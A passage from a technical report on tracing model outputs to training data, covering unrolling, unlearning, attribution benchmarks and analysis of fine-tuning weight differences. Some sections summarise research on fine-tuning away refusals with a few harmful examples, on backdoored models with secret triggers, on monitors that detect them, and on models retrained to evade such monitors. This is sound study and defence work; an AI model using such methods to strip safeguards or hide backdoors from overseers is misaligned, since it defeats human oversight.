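The optimizer is another source of error. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that the usual unrolling formula assumes plain gradient descent, even when the model was trained with AdamW. They derived a version for AdamW and compared both formulas with the effect of leaving an example out of one step. For a small network trained on handwritten digits at a learning rate of 0.0001, the AdamW version raised the correlation with that effect from 0.12 to 0.51, and it also did better on two language models. At a learning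 rate of 0.001, however, its correlation was only 0.09. Errors grow with the size of each step and with the number of steps that follow.

Wang and colleagues proved that the error stays bounded however long training lasts, if the learning rate is low enough for the length of the run. Real runs may be less stable. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, applied MAGIC to small language models that were learning arithmetic from scratch. As they backpropagated through the run, the derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, growth at that rate exceeds a factor of 10⁵⁰, and 45% of the scores overflowed. Capping the derivative kept the scores finite, but their correlation with retraining was about 0.2, no better than chance given the small number of tests. Over stretches of 100 steps, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99. So MAGIC could predict the effect of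 leaving out a text when training ended soon afterwards, but not when tens of thousands of steps followed.

### With only the final model

All the unrolling methods need checkpoints or a repeatable run. Someone who downloads a model usually has neither, though the training data may be public. Wei and colleagues therefore measure how sensitive the finished model is to an example, instead of the example's contribution through training.

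They train the finished model a little more in two separate runs, one on all the data and one on all the data except one example, and compare the outputs. They subtract the full-data run because a model that hasn't converged will change with any further training. They repeat the procedure with up to 100 random data orders and average the results.

The procedure also takes a lot of computation, but Wei and colleagues show that familiar methods approximate it. If further training is brief, the sensitivity is proportional to the gradient dot product at the final weights, which is TracIn with only the last checkpoint. Including the curvature gives influence functions. In their experiments, the dot product matched brief further training best, but the match weakened as training continued. The match with influence functions lasted longer but was never as close. On an image classifier and a fine-tuned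 text classifier, all the matches were much weaker than on tabular data, and Wei and colleagues concede that some may not count as matches.

For the two copies, the sensitivity after convergence is zero. Further training with or without either copy leaves the weight at 1. A third copy that was never in the training set would get the same score, and so would both copies if someone had set the model's weight to 1 by hand.

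### Unlearning by subtraction

One line of research has put the difference between contributions and counterfactual effects to a practical test. European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and a model trained on the data may still reveal it. Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, proposed keeping a log of every weight update and of the examples in each batch. When someone asks for deletion, the developer subtracts all the updates from batches that contained that person's data:

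θ′ = θ − Σ_b Δ_b

In the dual form, undoing a batch's update removes the corresponding terms from every layer and leaves all later terms unchanged. Graves and colleagues state that the result differs from retraining. If training used batches 0, 1 and 2, undoing batch 1 doesn't give the model that training on only batches 0 and 2 would have produced, because without batch 1 the update from batch 2 would have been different.

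They tested the method on a network trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-100, using attacks that try to reconstruct what a class looks like or find out whether a record was in the training data. Subtraction protected against these attacks better than the other methods they tried, and it did little harm to accuracy when there was little data to remove. When many batches were affected, the model needed some fine-tuning to recover. But these tests measure what leaks from the model, and a model can pass them without being close to a retrained one.

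*Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) notes that performance also drops more with larger batches. This is partly because undoing a batch of 128 to remove one image also undoes the learning from the other 127. With 60,000 images in such batches, deleting 100 scattered images means undoing about a fifth of all the updates. Under plain gradient descent, a record of keys and error signals would avoid this, because one could subtract only the deleted example's terms. But the later updates would still be the ones computed with that example's influence.

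*Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022) calls the method imperfect forgetting without guarantees, and notes that handling two deletion requests one after the other gives the same result as handling them together. Retraining also has this property, but the intermediate results can differ. For the two copies, subtraction lowers the output from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0, while retraining gives 1 after the first request and 0 after the second.

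In *Unrolling SGD*, Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021) measure the gap as "verification error", the distance between the weights after approximate unlearning and the weights after retraining without the example. In the table above, subtracting one copy gives a verification error of 0.01 after two steps, about 0.2 after 10 and almost 0.5 after 50.

To see where the error comes from, Thudi and colleagues expanded training around the initial weights. To first order, the example's gradient at every step equals its gradient at the initial weights, so unlearning only requires adding that gradient back, scaled by the learning rate and the number of times training used the example. The error consists of the remaining terms, which describe how earlier updates changed later gradients. Thudi and colleagues used these terms to derive an estimate of the verification error that requires no retraining, and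 found that the estimate correlated strongly with the verification error.

They also added a penalty to the training loss that makes the weights move less overall as the model converges. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and film reviews, this reduced the verification error with little loss of accuracy. The penalty works because later error signals hardly depend on earlier examples if the weights hardly move. Contributions and effects nearly agree in the first rows of the table for the same reason.

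### In defence of contributions

Contributions are still valid even though they are not causal effects. Suppose two friends each pay half the price of a present that either would have bought alone. Removing one friend would not change the present, but that friend still paid half. Contributions likewise record what each training example added to the layer's output, and for a given layer and query this record is exact, without assumptions about convergence, smoothness or the size of the training set.

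Contributions also add up to the output. The two copies contribute 0.5 each and the output is 1. Their individual counterfactual effects are both zero, although the model would have learned nothing without the pair. This can also happen with real data. When Lee and colleagues removed all the worked examples from part of the training in the arithmetic experiments, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of data at random. The worked examples had the same format as the test, which probably made them especially hard to replace. Yet their average score was close to zero, so adding up the individual scores would have suggested that they hardly mattered.

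Counterfactual effects are more useful for deciding what to remove, but they depend on the details of the imagined run that replaces the real one. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different random seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, the rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations below 0.1. Contributions also vary from run to run, but they involve no imagined run. They describe how this particular model got its weights. By contribution, half of the output of 1 came from each copy, whereas leave-one-out retraining would credit neither.

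## Tracing a fine-tuned model's outputs to its fine-tuning examples

Computing contributions requires a record of training, and a fine-tuning run is the easiest to record because it is short. Its starting weights, W₀, are also known. Under plain gradient descent, the outer products from the run add up to exactly the fine-tuned weights minus W₀.

For a given query, the fine-tuning examples' contributions therefore add up to the whole change in the layer's output. But the dual form does not explain W₀q, which contains all of pretraining's contribution.

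Decomposing a fine-tuned layer over its fine-tuning examples leaves out what the model learned in pretraining, which can be most of what we want to know. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned the chat version of Llama2-7B on 20 harmful requests paired with answers that complied. The model's rate of compliance with the other harmful requests in the same collection rose from 0.24% to 91%. Twenty examples can hardly have taught it how to do so many different harmful things. It must have learned most of this in pretraining, and fine-tuning mainly stopped it from refusing. Even a perfect decomposition would only link the change to the 20 examples, without showing where the instructions in a given answer came from.

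### The size of the record

Suppose the fine-tuning data has 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each, and training goes through them once. This gives every layer 5 million token positions. At two bytes per number, the keys of a layer with 4,096 inputs take up 41 GB. With a rank-16 LoRA adapter, each key has only 16 numbers, so the keys take up 160 MB.

The error signals are as long as the layer's output, with or without an adapter. For the whole of Llama2-7B, which has 32 blocks with seven matrices each, the totals would be roughly:

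| | Keys | Error signals |
|---|---|---|
| One layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, full fine-tuning | 41 GB | 41 GB |
| The same layer, rank-16 adapter | 0.16 GB | 41 GB |
| All layers of Llama2-7B, full fine-tuning | 7.5 TB | 13.6 TB |
| All layers of Llama2-7B, rank-16 adapters | 36 GB | 13.6 TB |

Three passes through the data would triple these numbers. Even so, a handful of large hard drives could hold the record.

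Most of the software for making such a record already exists. The library by Liu and colleagues can save each layer's inputs and output gradients to disk during training, without changes to the training loop. For an adapter, the dual form of LoRA uses the inputs and output gradients captured at the matrix B. One would also have to save the learning rates and, for Adam, work out the divisors.

Most attribution systems store something smaller. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) compress each example's gradient with random projections, then approximate the result by one or a few outer products. They used this to search 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for a 70-billion-parameter model without recomputing the training gradients for each new batch of queries. However, they sum the gradient over all of an example's tokens before compressing it, so the stored version doesn't show which token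 was responsible.

None of the studies discussed here has applied the per-layer dual form directly to a fine-tuned language model. Katz and colleagues came closest with their single-step edits. Evidence on real fine-tuning runs comes from related scores, which compare gradients or internal vectors and mostly use only the finished model.

### Fictitious facts

It is hard to check an attribution method without knowing where a model learned something. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, solved this by inventing facts for the model to learn. For their benchmark, CATT, they fine-tuned the language model Qwen3.5-4B with LoRA on documents about 50 invented functions, each returning the same value for every input. The documents came in seven styles, such as tutorials and cheat sheets. The test prompts had the form "The output of f(67) is", which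 Yu and colleagues had kept out of the documents. With five or more documents per function, the models answered every prompt correctly.

Each attribution method then ranked the training documents for each prompt. If N documents describe the function, the score is the fraction of those N that appear among the N highest-ranked documents. A random ranking scores 0.02.

| Method | 1 document per fact | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
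|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Final-layer similarity | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Word matching | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

TRAK compares compressed gradients and corrects for the overlap between different training examples. EK-FAC here means influence functions that use the EK-FAC approximation of the Hessian. Final-layer similarity compares the finished model's internal vectors at the last token of each text. Word matching uses BM25, a standard search formula that gives more weight to rare words.

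BM25 does so well because the function's unique name appears in both the prompt and the right documents. But it doesn't use the model, so it would give the same ranking if the model had learned nothing.

TRAK and EK-FAC may decline partly because the model sees each document fewer times as the number of documents per fact grows. Yu and colleagues kept training at about 1,000 steps, so the model saw each document 200 times when there was one per fact but only four times when there were 50. Each document's share in teaching the fact also shrinks when 49 others teach the same thing.

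In a harder version, Yu and colleagues added one distractor for every document. Each distractor is a single line about a different function that returns the same value, written in exactly the format of the test prompts. Averaged over the five columns, TRAK's score fell from 0.36 to zero, EK-FAC's from 0.59 to 0.06, and final-layer similarity's from 0.10 to zero. BM25 still scored 0.96.

Yu and colleagues count every distractor as irrelevant, which is right in the sense that the models trained without distractors answered at least as accurately. But each distractor trained the model to give the right value after the words "The output of", so it may well have contributed to the answer without being necessary, like one of the two copies in the earlier example.

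### Why learned tokens vanish from the gradients

Yu and colleagues trace much of the failure to the loss function. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The usual cross-entropy loss is −log p. An alternative is the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)]. The gradients of these two losses point in the same direction but differ in length:

∇L_cross-entropy = (1 − p) ∇L_log-odds

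The same factor made the late 6 contribute so little in the earlier example with digits. When attribution uses the finished model, it gives very little weight to the tokens that matter most. Suppose the model has learned to give the answer token a probability of 0.999, while an unpredictable word in the same document gets 0.3. The factor is 0.001 for the answer and 0.7 for the other word, so the irrelevant word counts 700 times as much. The answer token then has almost no effect on the average over the whole document.

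The remedy has two parts. Yu and colleagues compute the training gradients with the log-odds loss, and they score each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens instead of all of them. These are the results for the gradient dot product, with distractors and 50 documents per fact:

| | All tokens | Ten highest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

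Across six methods and all of the tasks, the two changes together raised the average score by 35 to 72 percentage points.

Some of this gain has a simpler cause, the difference in document length. The distractors have about 12 tokens and the real documents about 240, so averaging over all tokens favours the distractors. With the log-odds loss, summing the token scores instead of averaging them was alone enough to raise the gradient dot product's score on the distractor task from 0.05 to 0.85.

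The remedy also worked less well on a second task, in which the model learned invented rules for sorting objects into two queues. For example, suitcases with a red strap go to one queue and all other suitcases go to the other. The test prompts used new nouns and new combinations of properties. EK-FAC did best among the gradient methods, but its score rose only from 0.19 to 0.55.

Error signals recorded during training should not have this problem, because p was presumably still small when training first reached an answer token. Yu and colleagues did not test this inference from the formula. Their closest comparison is TracIn, computed from eight checkpoints with the cross-entropy loss. It averaged 0.21 on the task without distractors, compared with 0.07 for the gradient dot product in the finished model. The improvement is modest, but the first checkpoint came after about 125 of the 1,000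 steps, when the model may already have learned many of the answers.

CATT would be a good place to test the inference. In the largest version without distractors, training processed about 2.4 million token positions. At the rank of 64 that Yu and colleagues used, the keys for all 248 adapted matrices would need only about 76 GB, although the error signals would need more. The gradient methods also take a lot of computation. Computing the EK-FAC scores and two simpler gradient scores for 5,000 documents took 39 hours in total on one A100 processor.

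The vanishing gradients may be less of a problem in ordinary fine-tuning, because Yu and colleagues trained their models unusually hard. The score of one model, trained on ten documents per function, fell from 49.5% to 31.5% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. A model that has seen each example only once or twice will usually be less certain of the answers.

### Documents that state a fact and documents that matter

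The log-odds score leaves out how wrong the model was, so it no longer estimates the effect of a training step on the usual loss. It might therefore be good at finding documents that state a fact but bad at predicting the effect of removing them from training. Yu and colleagues tested this by retraining, using an existing benchmark built from Wikipedia sentences. They fine-tuned mT5-small on 1.56 million examples and chose 50 facts that it had learned. Each method selected 11,522 training examples to remove, matching the number of examples that state one of the 50 facts.

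| Examples removed | Share of the fact-stating examples removed | Drop in accuracy on the 50 facts |
|---|---|---|
| All fact-stating examples | 100% | 9 points |
| BM25's selection | 76% | 15 points |
| TRAK's selection, original version | 13% | 8 points |
| TRAK's selection, log-odds | 24% | 40 points |
| EK-FAC's selection, cross-entropy | 17% | 30 points |
| EK-FAC's selection, log-odds | 27% | 44 points |

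So the log-odds versions predicted the effects of removal better too. More surprisingly, removing every example known to state the facts (first row) did much less damage than removing the examples EK-FAC chose, three quarters of which state none of the facts.

Yu and colleagues explain that some of the top-ranked examples teach what answers to a certain kind of question look like. Consistent with this, the log-odds selections also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same kind by 8 to 15 points. The model's extensive pretraining may also have made some of the fact-stating examples easy to replace. A method can therefore be excellent at finding sources that support an answer, as BM25 is, and still miss most of the examples that shaped it.

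In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in models trained from scratch. Their study does not test fine-tuning, but its controls are unusually good. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences containing a particular grammatical construction or fact, and tested attribution only on cases that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong.

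The training sentences were ranked by their influence on a correct test sentence minus their influence on an incorrect one. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained the construction being tested. The influence ranking reached at most 30% for reflexives such as "himself", where BM25 scored 100%, and at most 35% for facts.

Many of the other sentences were still relevant. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn that "The boy hurt himself" is correct. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for facts mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France, and only 19% mentioned both. Filtering out the sentences about a fact lowered accuracy by only three to four points on facts with enough support in the training data.

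Text length again distorted the results. About a fifth of the top sentences for facts were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight.

### How far the methods agree

The choice of method would matter less if different methods usually picked the same examples. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on models they fine-tuned with LoRA. They used seven base models with up to 8 billion parameters and five datasets, covering general instructions, mathematics, code, reading comprehension and facts. The methods compare gradients, the model's internal vectors, embeddings from a separate model, or words.

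Methods of different kinds agreed very little. The rankings from gradients and from embeddings, for example, were almost uncorrelated. Schoenegger and Roth also tried an easier test, predicting from one method's scores which of two training examples another method would rank higher, where guessing is right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods were of the same kind. Among pairs of different kinds, only the pair of word matching and embeddings exceeded 65%. The pattern was much the same across all the base models.

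This low agreement makes sense under the dual form, because internal vectors resemble the keys, while a gradient also includes the error signal. But Schoenegger and Roth's comparison can't isolate the effect of the error signals, because their gradients cover all the adapted layers and every token, while their internal vectors come from the final layer (although one method uses attention patterns from every layer).

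Their prediction test is also more lenient than it sounds, because it fits a separate weight for each test example and that weight can be negative. Two methods that rank the training examples in opposite order would pass it perfectly. This may be why influence functions and the plain gradient dot product predicted each other's choices well, although their rankings hardly correlated. For someone tracing an output, a reversed ranking is a serious disagreement, because the examples that one method scores as supporting the answer are the ones the other scores as working against it.

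Schoenegger and Roth did not test which method is right. They warn that someone making a claim about a dataset could pick a method that supports it, even if other methods contradict it.

### Conflicting results for similarity of internal vectors

Final-layer similarity was nearly useless in CATT, but Li and colleagues had found it far better than influence functions on Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. They fine-tuned both models with LoRA and tested whether each method could match a test example with training examples from the same category. The table gives their results for Llama2-7B. "Top match" is how often the highest-ranked training example was in the test example's category. "Coverage" is the share of the top c training examples that were in that category, where c is the number of training examples per category.

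| Task | Top match, best gradient method | Top match, final-layer similarity | Coverage, best gradient method | Coverage, final-layer similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, half of the data | 95% | 98% | 66% | 98% |
| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 7% | 98% | 14% | 51% |
| Five emotions | 33% | 89% | 28% | 48% |
| Ten ways of rewriting a sentence | 39% | 100% | 24% | 98% |
| Ten types of arithmetic problem | 99% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
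| Five backdoor triggers | 43% | 100% | 27% | 91% |

Li and colleagues attribute the failure of influence functions to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian and to uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged. Their most basic objection is that influence functions measure changes in the weights, which need not correspond to changes in behaviour.

Both groups compared the final layer's vectors at the last token, so their results most likely conflict because they counted different things as a correct match. Li and colleagues counted any example from the same category as correct, and the categories differ in obvious ways. For example, a request for instructions on insider trading retrieved one for instructions on identity theft, which begins with the same words. In CATT, all the documents describe similar functions in similar styles, and the method has to find the ones about a particular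 function. A vector that represents the kind of text will do well on the first task and badly on the second.

Schoenegger and Roth's examples fit this explanation. When they used final-layer similarity to find the nearest neighbours of individual mathematics problems, the neighbours sometimes had similar formatting but no obvious connection in content.

Using the last token probably also hurt more in CATT. A model uses its final vector to predict the next token. At the end of "The output of f(67) is", that vector should represent the answer, but at the end of a finished document it represents whatever might follow, and the answer may have come a hundred tokens earlier. The distractors look like the prompts throughout, and final-layer similarity ranked them above the real documents essentially every time.

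CATT's results are comparable to coverage rather than to the top-match score, and coverage varied much more. For Mistral-7B with 8% harmful data, the top match was harmful 96% of the time, but coverage was only 16%. So final-layer similarity could almost always find one harmful example but missed most of the others, which would be a problem for anyone trying to clean a dataset.

These results don't carry over directly to the attention weights of the dual form. Those weights compare the query with every token position in every layer, so they can locate an answer in the middle of a document, which a single vector from the end cannot do. But like final-layer similarity, they would probably be high for a distractor in the same format as the prompt, in many layers. Only the distractor's error signals could show whether it had pushed the model towards the answer.

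## Reading a fine-tuned model without its training record

By July 2025, the model-sharing site Hugging Face offered more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B alone, as Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) note in *Watch the Weights*. Developers often publish such models without the training data, let alone a record of keys and error signals. Someone who wants to know what a model learned may therefore have only its weights before and after fine-tuning. Subtracting one from the other gives the weight difference, which under plain gradient descent is the familiar sum:

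ΔW = Σ_t e_t x_tᵀ

### One matrix, many training sets

The weight difference ΔW limits what the keys (the training inputs) and the values (their error signals) could have been, because it responds only to directions spanned by the keys and its output is always a combination of the values. After fine-tuning on ten tokens with independent keys and independent error signals, ΔW would identify the ten-dimensional space that each set spans. In real runs the keys usually span every direction, so the useful information is how strongly ΔW responds to each one.

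The keys can't be recovered from this because, as the earlier two-step example showed, different keys and values can give the same matrix. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the earlier run of 10,000 examples would produce about 41 billion numbers in keys and error signals, while ΔW has 17 million.

Real keys have to come from real text, which also determines the error signals. This constraint rules out most of the alternatives, and the other layers' matrices rule out more. Different datasets can still produce nearly the same weights, because adding a passage that the model already predicts almost perfectly produces error signals close to zero.

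Adam makes ΔW even harder to read because it rescales each weight separately, so the rows of ΔW are no longer combinations of keys. In a LoRA adapter trained by plain gradient descent, the columns of BA are still combinations of error signals, but the rows of BA are combinations of the rows of A, which started out random. So after a short LoRA run, it should be easier to tell what the fine-tuning added to the output than which inputs the adapter responds to.

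When a thousand training inputs share a direction and their error signals agree, their contributions add up to a large term in ΔW, while the contribution of a single unusual example is lost among the others. We should therefore expect to recover a topic or a habit more easily than a document.

### Traces in unrelated text

A narrow fine-tuning run can be recognisable from a model's activations even on text unrelated to the fine-tuning data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the original and fine-tuned models on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts. At the middle layer, they subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the results over the texts, which gave one activation difference for each of the five positions.

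They interpreted these vectors in three ways. The logit lens lists the tokens closest to each vector. Patchscope inserts the vector into a prompt in which every word is followed by a copy of itself, so the model tends to name whatever the vector represents. Steering adds a multiple of the vector at every position while the fine-tuned model generates text. For a model trained on false facts about baking, Patchscope's top tokens included "Culinary". With steering, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with a method for baking a cake.

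The test set had 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned a false fact from synthetic documents, typically 40,000 of them. Six had been trained on a narrow kind of harmful advice, such as risky investment tips. This training makes models misbehave more widely. Six played a game in which they had to hint at a secret word. One had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

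An agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had been fine-tuned for, and another model graded its answer from 1 to 5. For the false facts, identifying the general topic was enough for a 2, and higher grades required specific claims.

| Agent | Prompts it could send to the models | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
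| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Without them | 50 | 39% | 1% |

So the agent usually found the topic but seldom the details. The cat-loving model also shows that the topic need not be visible in the training data. It had trained only on numbers, yet its top Patchscope tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". The trace reflected what the model had learned, and searching the training data for texts about cats would not have found the cause.

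Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. When every training document is about cake, the model can lower its loss by representing cake all the time. They tested this by resetting the fine-tuned model's activations to their values before fine-tuning, along the trace direction only. Loss rose on the fine-tuning data. On general web text, it fell for two of three models and rose slightly for the third, by no more than it did when they reset random directions.

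Mixing general text into the fine-tuning data weakened the trace considerably, even at one general document for every ten fine-tuning documents. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2. In one small Llama model, the trace fell to baseline at the one-to-ten ratio, but the model also learned the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

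Comparing the models' outputs works better on such mixtures. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) ran both models on ordinary web text and listed the tokens that the fine-tuned model most often scored higher than the original did. These lists contained more relevant tokens than those from activation differences at every mixture tested, up to two parts general text to one part fine-tuning data.

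### A shared component as a possible explanation

The dual form suggests how a layer could come to add the same vector to any text. (This explanation is the report's own inference, and none of these papers tests it.) Suppose that all inputs to a layer have a large component c in common, so that a training input is x_t = c + d_t and a test input is q = c + d_q. The attention weight is then

x_t · q = |c|² + c · d_t + c · d_q + d_t · d_q

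If |c|² is much larger than the other terms, every attention weight is about |c|², whatever the two texts are about. The layer then adds approximately

|c|² Σ_t e_t

to its output for any input. It behaves as though fine-tuning had trained a bias.

At the top of the network, where error signals point towards the correct tokens and away from the others, Σ e_t points towards the tokens that appeared in the fine-tuning data more often than the model predicted. For documents about baking, these would include "cake". Mixing in general text would weaken the sum, because a constant push towards "cake" worsens predictions on that text, producing opposing error signals.

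A constant vector can't be the complete explanation. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), prompts related to the secret-word game shifted the activations of models trained on it roughly three to five times as far as neutral prompts did. Even if a constant vector explains all of the shift on neutral text, it explains only a fifth to a third of the shift on related text. Kocher and colleagues also found that different contexts bring out different parts of the fine-tuning. They took a model trained on both cake baking and code comments and grouped the tokens that rose together on web text. One group was about baking and another mostly about code. If the model added the same vector everywhere, the two topics would always rise together. The cat-loving model is harder to explain because its error signals near the output should point towards numbers,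 so any direction related to cats would have to come from the lower layers.

A first test requires only the original and fine-tuned weights. One could run the original model on unrelated texts, record each layer's inputs, and multiply each input by that layer's ΔW. The resulting vectors should be nearly parallel. The inputs should come from the original model because the fine-tuned model's inputs already include changes from earlier layers. With a recorded fine-tuning run, one could also check that the attention weights are nearly equal and that the added vector points along Σ e_t.

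The most direct test would be to replace each training update e_t x_tᵀ with e_t (x_t − m)ᵀ, where m is the layer's average input on general text. This removes most of the shared component from the keys. If the explanation is right, the trace should largely disappear, even with no general text in the training data.

### The leading directions of the weight difference

The decomposition into singular values, which came up earlier with Muon, gives the weight difference a much shorter list of keys and values:

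ΔW = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

The list runs from the largest σ_i to the smallest. The keys v_i are usually mixtures of the training inputs, and the values u_i are usually mixtures of the error signals. For example, if the training inputs (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have error signals (1, 0) and (0, 1), the leading key is (0.89, 0.45), which points halfway between the two inputs. Its value is (0.71, 0.71), the direction of the summed error signals. The second key points along the difference between the inputs, and σ_2 is half of σ_1.

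The leading pair therefore tends to capture what the training inputs have in common. If a shared component explains the traces in unrelated text, a layer's leading u_i should point in nearly the same direction as the vector the layer adds to such text. This can also be tested without the training record.

Zhong and Raghunathan used these directions to monitor models. They took the matrices that write each block's results back into the network and kept the 20 leading values u_i from each. They measured the range of cosine similarities between the activations and each direction on ordinary chats, then flagged any text with a similarity outside that range. They tested nine kinds of backdoored model, in which a secret trigger switches off the refusal of harmful requests. For eight of them, the monitor caught at least 93% of triggered responses, with false alarms on less than 1% of ordinary text.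 For the ninth, it caught 67%. They attribute the lower rate to trigger words, such as "OpenAI", that were also common in the ordinary chats.

They also looked for unknown changes in three published chat models. They ran a million transcripts through each model and had GPT-5.1 summarise the transcripts that matched each direction most and least. In Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 directions involved emoji, compared with one or two in the OLMo and Llama models. Qwen used emoji in half of 50 suitable replies, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. The method can only reveal behaviour that occurs in the transcripts, so it would probably miss a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

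OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could compare the directions with it. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up only about 0.1% of the data but accounted for three directions, while political content made up 2% to 4% and accounted for none. They conclude that the presence of data may not be enough to change behaviour. This is consistent with the dual form, since a text's error signals may be small or may cancel. The leading directions therefore don't reliably show how much of a dataset each topic makes up.

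One can also read the directions as words, without transcripts. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* tested this on backdoored versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. It decoded the leading u_i with a refined Jacobian lens, and a word naming the hidden behaviour was among the first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. A developer can train or rewrite a model to evade weight-based or activation-based methods, and no single method withstood both kinds of evasion.

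The same paper used the keys v_i to look for triggers. It ran each token in the vocabulary through the fine-tuned model and checked how well the token's internal vector matched the leading keys in the first eight layers, where a vector still mostly represents the current token. The trigger ranked first or second, except when the hidden behaviour dominated the training data, in which case words from the behaviour ranked first. But the trigger ranked just as high in a control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers. The keys therefore indicate what the model learned to read, as the dual form would suggest, and one still has to test whether a candidate trigger activates a hidden behaviour.

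### Selecting substitute training data

The weight difference can also be used to search for documents. Suppose a candidate document gives a layer the input x and would produce the error signal e. The dot product of its update with ΔW is

⟨e xᵀ, ΔW⟩ = eᵀ ΔW x = Σ_t (x_t · x)(e_t · e)

The right-hand side is the candidate's total gradient similarity to all the training inputs. We can compute it without knowing any of them, because ΔW already contains the sum. But the total doesn't show whether the candidate closely matches a few training inputs or vaguely resembles thousands.

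Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, built a search method called SELECT on the dot product with the weight difference. For a classifier, it works as follows:

1. The fine-tuned model labels every document in a public collection.
2. The program computes each document's gradient for the last layer only. It does this at several points on the straight line between the original and fine-tuned weights, as a substitute for the missing checkpoints, and compresses the results.
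3. It chooses documents one at a time so that their combined update points as closely as possible from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones.

Choosing the documents with the highest individual scores works badly, presumably because they are all of the same kind. On AG News, which sorts news stories into four subjects, a model trained on the top scorers reached only 48% accuracy, well below random selection. (As printed, the objective is a plain dot product, for which step 3 would give the same selection as individual scores. The code probably normalises the total so that its direction matters.)

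Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 medium on 10,000 examples of each task, and SELECT then chose 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. The table gives the accuracy of new models trained on each set:

| Task | Random passages | SELECT | True training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 4 classes | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| DBPedia, 14 classes | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB film reviews, 2 classes | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

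Much of the performance on AG News comes from the labels. Guessing would score 25%, while random passages with the fine-tuned model's labels score 65.6%. Selecting the passages instead of drawing them at random adds another 14 points. Accuracy also depends on the collection the passages come from, and was only 36% with film reviews as the source.

SELECT finds useful substitutes but doesn't recover the original data. Morris and colleagues used sentence embeddings to measure the distance in meaning between the selected texts and the true ones. The distance was 1.11 for random passages, 1.07 for SELECT's, and 0.69 when they replaced all the selected texts with true training examples. So Wikipedia passages can push the weights in roughly the right direction without closely resembling the news stories. Morris and colleagues also added true training data to the collection, and the results improved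 as the share of true data grew. That alone doesn't show that SELECT can pick out the true examples, because random selection from the same collection would improve too.

In a test on general web text with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, Morris and colleagues found that SELECT's data gave the best results when the model under study had trained with plain gradient descent. One would expect this from the dual form, because the weight difference is a plain sum of gradients only in that case. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 1.97 with plain gradient descent, 2.15 with Adam and 2.44 with AdamW.

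*WARP* (2026) aims for less detail, estimating what share of the fine-tuning data came from each of several known domains. It does this by measuring how well sample texts from each domain align with a simulated path between the two sets of weights. It needs labelled samples from the source of the data, so it couldn't discover a domain missing from those samples.

### Training a model to describe the difference

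Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, had the fine-tuned model describe its own changes. They made thousands of small fine-tuned models with known changes and trained a single LoRA adapter to work with all of them. When someone adds this adapter to another fine-tuned model and asks what topic that model was trained on, the combined model should give the right answer.

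In the first experiment, each model referred to a particular topic, such as basketball, only when the prompt began with a secret three-digit code. The adapter trained on 4,660 of these models and was tested without the codes on 100 others. On Qwen3-4B, its answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic, while the fine-tuned models' own answers to direct questions scored 1.21. In a second experiment, each model had trained on 100 versions of one news story, and an adapter asked for the headline scored 4.22.

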